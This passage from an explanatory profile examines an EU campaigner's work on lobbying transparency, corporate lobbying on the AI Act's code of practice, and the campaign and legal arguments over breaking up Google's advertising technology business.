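The complaints about register entries had more direct results. In December 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO complained that Amazon was declaring too little. Amazon had put its lobbying costs at €2.75 million, yet its register data for 2023 showed payments of between €2.09 million and €3.1 million to consultancies alone. *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the company raised its figure to at least €4.5 million by March 2024 and later to €5 million. Overall, the figure rose by 82 per cent. Amazon said that it updates its entry in line with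 the guidelines.

Allied for Startups had underreported for years before a complaint made it correct its entry, according to a post that LobbyControl (2025) shared. To give an idea of the scale, LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)* lists costs of €100,000 to €199,999 for 2020 and the equivalent of three full-time lobbyists, which leaves less than €67,000 per lobbyist for salary, office and all other costs.

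The correction shows that the entry was wrong, but it is not evidence that sponsors dictate the association's positions. Bank's only documented part in the matter was sharing the news.

The SOMO conversation is Bank's only long documented interview from these years, and his other documented statements are mostly short press quotations. His known visit to Parliament in November 2025 was for a discussion of merger rules, apparently not a formal hearing on lobbying.

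The briefing proposes modest remedies. It invites members of Parliament to read the groups' research, take a guided walk past the lobby offices, report suspicious lobbying through a confidential website called LobbyLeaks and join colleagues who support the initiative. These steps would help a member recognise a front group but would not affect its funding.

### Bank's part in the work on the AI Act

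Bank had little visible part in the two organisations' work on artificial intelligence. Camille Schyns wrote the first large study, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, for Corporate Europe Observatory in February 2023. Vranken spoke for the follow-up study later that year, and Vranken and Felix Duffy spoke for the joint research of March 2024. SOMO's 2026 article likewise featured Bank on the DSA and the DMA and Vranken on the AI Act. Bank has made few known statements on AI, and the findings below are his colleagues'.

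The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not specifically cover general-purpose AI models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that develop such models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* reported that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, and 66 per cent of those held by members of Parliament, were with corporate interests. Meta alone sent governments 134 pages of proposed changes.

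European startups had good access too. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found that the German firm Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings with its government between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The French firm Mistral AI had a former state secretary for digital affairs, Cédric O, among its co-founders. France, Germany and Italy opposed strict binding rules for these models. The campaigners concluded that the final Act largely exempted the models, leaving only a few transparency duties.

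That goes too far, because the Act requires companies behind the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. But it left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which then became the subject of the argument.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes how nearly 400 organisations took part in drafting the code. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the process. The other 350 or so had to submit questions in advance and could speak only if they had a slot. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google, however, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission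 to include civil society.

The investigation also contains the best evidence in this body of work that lobbying changed a text, because the companies' request can be compared with an earlier draft and a later one that matches it. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change.

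The chairs may instead have accepted a legal argument from the companies. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much smaller systems can discriminate too. Even then, the companies still had better opportunities to make their case than their critics did.

The final code of July 2025 also does not include discrimination among the four risks that signatories must always assess. Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could fine their developers from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and to postpone its duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. It did not propose to postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

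## Why does Bank want Google's advertising business broken up?

As Bank sees it, market power and lobbying power go together because "tech monopolies defend their business models". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A company that dominates a market earns more than it could under competition.
2. It therefore has more money for politics and more to lose from a new rule, so it lobbies harder.
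3. Its lobbying weakens rules and their enforcement, which protects its dominance.
4. Transparency rules show who lobbies but leave the dominance in place, so the EU has to reduce market power as well.

Bank's 2021 demands, which covered the companies' business model as well as lobbying rules, imply the last step. LobbyControl and Rebalance Now also signed People vs Big Tech's joint declaration, *Break Up Big Tech*, which argues that technology companies use their vast profits to influence political debate and interfere with laws.

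The claim about profits is well supported in online advertising, where the European Commission found that Google's conduct had reinforced its ability to charge a high fee.

It is less clear that these profits explain the lobbying. Google declared €4.5 million for lobbying the EU in 2025, which is less than it takes in from Europe in an hour, so a much smaller Google could afford the same lobbyists. The company's potential losses are a better explanation. But banks also lobby heavily, although no single bank dominates Europe.

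The evidence that lobbying protects dominance is mixed. The Digital Markets Act passed despite the companies' opposition, with some concessions. In the advertising case, the most visible pressure came from Washington. Tomaso Duso, an economist at the research institute DIW Berlin, wrote in DIW Wochenbericht (2025) that on a Monday the Commission postponed its announcement, and that many people feared for the independence of European competition policy. The Commission fined Google that Friday.

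A lobby register does not reduce a company's market share. But selling an advertising exchange would leave Google with its search engine, YouTube and Android, and with nearly as much to spend on politics as before. Bank's political argument is a reason to worry about concentration in general, but the case for this sale depends on how the advertising market works.

### How an advertisement reaches a web page

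Adtech places display ads, such as the banners beside a newspaper article. It does not cover the ads in search results. Three tools are involved:

1. When a reader opens a page, the newspaper's **publisher ad server** offers the empty space for sale. Google's is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP).
2. **Ad exchanges** pass the offer on and hold auctions for it. Google's exchange is AdX.
3. **Buying tools** bid automatically on behalf of advertisers. Google has two, Google Ads and Display & Video 360 (DV360).

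Each exchange returns its best bid, and the ad server picks the winner.

In this invented example, one company owns the newspaper's ad server, one of two exchanges and the buying tool that a shoe shop uses. A travel agency bids €5.00 per thousand views through the rival exchange. The shoe shop would pay up to €6.00, but its buying tool bids €4.80 to try to get a lower price. Each exchange keeps 10 per cent of the price.

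| | Neither exchange sees the other's bid | The ad server tells its owner's exchange the rival bid | Later, after the rival has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival exchange's bid | €5.00 | €5.00 | none |
| Owner's exchange's bid | €4.80 | €5.01 | €5.01 |
| Winner | Rival | Owner | Owner |
| Exchange's fee | €0.50 (10%) | €0.50 (10%) | €1.00 (20%) |
| Newspaper receives | €4.50 | €4.51 | €4.01 |

When the ad server reveals the rival exchange's bid, the newspaper gains a cent and the rival loses a sale. If that happens often enough, the rival may close, and the owner can then double its fee. The owner can speed this up by having its buying tool send the shop's bids only to its own exchange. The last column keeps the bid at €5.01 for comparison, although it would probably be lower without a rival.

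A newspaper selling ad space wants a high price, while a shoe shop buying it wants a low one. The company that acts for both earns most by sending the sale through its own exchange, whether or not that suits either customer.

### The Commission's decision

On 5 September 2025, the European Commission found that Google was dominant in publisher ad servers and ad-buying tools, and that it had favoured its own ad exchange, AdX, on both sides of the market since at least 2014 (*Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). Google's ad server, DFP, gave AdX the value of the best competing bid, and its buying tool, Google Ads, mostly avoided rival exchanges. The Commission ordered Google to stop favouring its own services and to end its conflicts of interest.

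Some businesses wanted action as well as campaigners. The complainants in the European Commission's full decision, *Google* (2025), include EPC, which represents publishers, and Equativ, a competing adtech company.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to propose its own solution rather than ordering a sale, but stated a "preliminary view" that only selling part of the business would end the conflicts of interest. Under EU law, it can impose a structural remedy, such as a sale, only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Bank's case for a breakup therefore depends on conduct rules being less effective, as well as on Google having broken the law.

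### The campaign for a sale

LobbyControl, where Bank still worked, began the campaign before the decision. On 12 May 2025 it launched a petition asking Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, to make Google sell parts of its business. The text, *Break the Google monopoly* (2025), names no author. It argued that fines and conduct requirements had not reduced Google's power, and that high fees and lost advertising income were harming the media.

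LobbyControl wrote in the petition that the Commission had already determined that Google was abusing its position in online advertising, but in May 2025 the Commission had only made a preliminary finding. The petition also covers advertising, search, the Chrome browser and Android together, although the EU's adtech case could not lead to the sale of Chrome or Android.

Protesters gathered outside the Commission's headquarters on 22 September. Müller said they chose the date because the American trial on remedies against Google began that day, according to Euractiv's *Protesters outside Berlaymont urge EU to break-up Google*. Bank shared other people's posts about the protest, including one that urged Ribera to resist pressure from inside the Commission as well as from across the Atlantic.

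Google presented its plan on 14 November, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Offers Ad Tech Tweaks in €3 Billion EU Antitrust Fight* (2025) reported. The plan would let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders and make Google's tools work better with competitors' tools, but Google would not sell any part of its advertising business. Three days later Bank, by then at Rebalance Now, called Google's control of the whole chain a huge conflict of interest and wrote that "only a breakup can solve it."

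Ribera called the offer "serious", and the Commission sought views from about 200 companies and other interested parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Proposals on Ad Tech Antitrust Compliance Tested by EU* (2025). In December, Rebalance Now, the Open Markets Institute and the Future of Tech Institute organised an open letter against the plan. More than 70 press freedom groups, businesses, experts and think tanks signed it, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Over 70 Public Interest Orgs Urge European Commission to Reject Google’s AdTech*.

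The letter's better argument is about enforcement. The Balanced Economy Project, one of the signatories, cited more than a decade of EU cases over Google's shopping service, Android and AdSense in which behavioural remedies had failed to curb the company's dominance. Those cases concerned other products, but they show how long enforcement can take. The group also noted that Europe had lost 30 per cent of its media jobs since Google bought the adtech firm DoubleClick in 2008. This is weak evidence of adtech's effect, because newspapers also lost classified advertising and readers to other websites in those years.

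Campaigners planned to pelt a Google logo with money near the Commission's headquarters on 4 September 2026, almost a year after the fine. In the press release, People vs Big Tech's *Google brings in more than €2 billion per week in EU* (2026), Bank said that Google had been able to act as "both referee and player in the same market". He argued that a break-up would restore competition, reduce conflicts of interest and show that no company is above Europe's competition rules. The last reason is political, whereas the law requires a remedy to be proportionate to the infringement and necessary to end it.

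The press release put Google's EU revenue at €288 million a day, which covers all of its business, including search and YouTube, not just adtech. The campaigners added up the revenue in the 2024 accounts of Google companies in 19 EU countries, which came to €105 billion, and applied the daily average to the year after the decision.

The total also looks too high. Alphabet reported revenue of about $102 billion, roughly €94 billion, for all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024. Adding up separate accounts may count payments between Google's subsidiaries twice. The total is more useful for roughly judging the size of the fine, which equals about ten days of revenue on the campaigners' numbers.

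They also cited three petitions. The one led by LobbyControl and Rebalance Now had 123,700 signatures, Avaaz's had 175,000 and WeMove Europe's had 88,000. Some people may have signed more than one.

### Google's case and the American ruling

Google is appealing against the Commission's decision. It says that adtech is highly competitive and changing fast, that its plan "fully addresses" the decision, and that a break-up would harm thousands of European publishers and advertisers who use its tools.

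Google's best evidence against a breakup comes from the American case. In a brief to the court, Google reported that the US government's lead economist had accepted under questioning by the judge that a sale would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well designed and enforced. This is Google's summary of the testimony, and Bank and his allies doubt that the rules would be enforced. The US Department of Justice (2025) argued that conduct rules would leave the underlying cause in place, namely Google's common control of the ad server, the exchange and the buying tool.

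Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. On 2 September 2026, two days before the Brussels action, she refused to order the sale of AdX. She also rejected the government's proposals that Google publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

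Her reasons became public on 16 September. She considered a break-up "neither realistic nor needed", as Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, reported. Instead, Google must:

- connect DFP and AdX to Prebid, the main system that publishers use to offer space to several exchanges at once;
- drop its rule against asking a higher minimum price from AdX than from other exchanges;
- not bring back "last look", the practice of showing AdX the best rival bid;
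- let publishers take their data to a competing ad server.

Brinkema had also said during the closing arguments that conduct rules can take effect during an appeal, while a sale would probably be harder to enforce before the appeal ends, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*.

Campaigners reacted before they could read Judge Brinkema's reasons. The Balanced Economy Project wrote in *On the Brink-ema of the Break Up* that the court had accepted the same offer Google had made in Brussels. That was an overstatement, because Brinkema had accepted most of the remedies both sides proposed, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*. The group also treated the Commission's preliminary view on a sale as a firm conclusion.

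Montoya (2026) made a more informed criticism in Tech Policy Press after the opinion was out. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* argues that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies. Montoya works for the Open Markets Institute, which co-organised the December letter.

The American ruling does not bind the Commission, but it makes a sale harder to justify. Google can now point to a court that examined similar conduct and thought behavioural remedies sufficient. But the Commission can watch how those remedies work. If Google's competitors gain little from them, Bank's argument will be much stronger.

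### What economists recommend, and what Google would sell

Two independent contributions from economists favour a structural remedy. In a newspaper commentary that DIW Berlin later reprinted, Duso wrote that a break-up might be the only lasting solution and noted that conduct rules are hard to enforce. He was giving his own opinion, not reporting a new study.

Alexander Witte and Jan Krämer published a study comparing the two kinds of remedy in the journal *Telecommunications Policy* in June 2025. They concluded that authorities would find it almost impossible to enforce conduct rules fully across millions of real-time auctions, according to the University of Passau's *Regulation alone is not enough*. The university doesn't name a client for the study. Witte belongs to a research group supported by the DFG, Germany's main public research funder.

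But they did not recommend the sale that the US government wanted. Bank's own statements call for a break-up without specifying which tools Google should give up, and the choice matters:

| Proposal | What Google would sell | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | AdX first, and the rest of DFP if necessary | Google's buying tools could still favour an exchange or ad server |
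| Balanced Economy Project | Ad Manager, which combines DFP and AdX | The new owner could favour its own exchange |
| Witte and Krämer | DV360; Google Ads would sell space only on Google's own sites | Google would still own both DFP and AdX |

Even the Balanced Economy Project's version of the breakup needs a rule on Google's conduct, requiring it to bid on rival exchanges. A sale would therefore reduce the need for supervision but not end it. Witte and Krämer's proposal would stop Google from bidding for ad space on other companies' websites, but in the hypothetical auction above, the ad server could still reveal the rival bid to the exchange owned by the same company.

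The economists give Bank good reason to doubt conduct rules. But they do not show that selling just any part of Google's advertising business would be enough, so his case would be stronger if he said which part he wants sold.

In September 2026, Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* described the American decision as a new obstacle to a break-up in Europe. By early December, fifteen months after the fine, the Commission had apparently still not decided on a remedy.

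### Merger control

Bank also wants the EU to stop companies from gaining this kind of power. Google got much of its position in adtech by buying DoubleClick, and undoing a purchase after 18 years is much harder than blocking it.

The EU's merger guidelines explain how the Commission judges whether a merger would harm competition. Bank discussed their review at the European Parliament on 19 November 2025, two days after his reply to Google's plan. He then wrote that stronger merger control was "urgently needed to push back corporate concentration". Rebalance Now had made the broader case in *Kernpunkte für eine faire und vielfältige Wirtschaft*, a paper for Germany's new government, warning that concentration holds back innovation and endangers democracy.

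The Commission's draft of spring 2026 went at least partly the other way. According to Paulic's *European Commission proposes to overhaul rules on mergers and acquisitions*, it was meant to help large European companies emerge. The draft would give companies detailed guidance on how to argue that a merger brings benefits, including innovation and investment that may take years to appear. Such benefits can be real, but the Commission would have to approve the merger before anyone knew whether they would appear.

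The review was still under way in September 2026, when the Commission scheduled a workshop on the long-term effects of mergers. The European Commission's *Review of the EU Merger Guidelines* names Oxera as the consultancy preparing the study, together with three academic economists. Oxera wrote its earlier reports on the DMA for industry, but it is preparing this study for the Commission.
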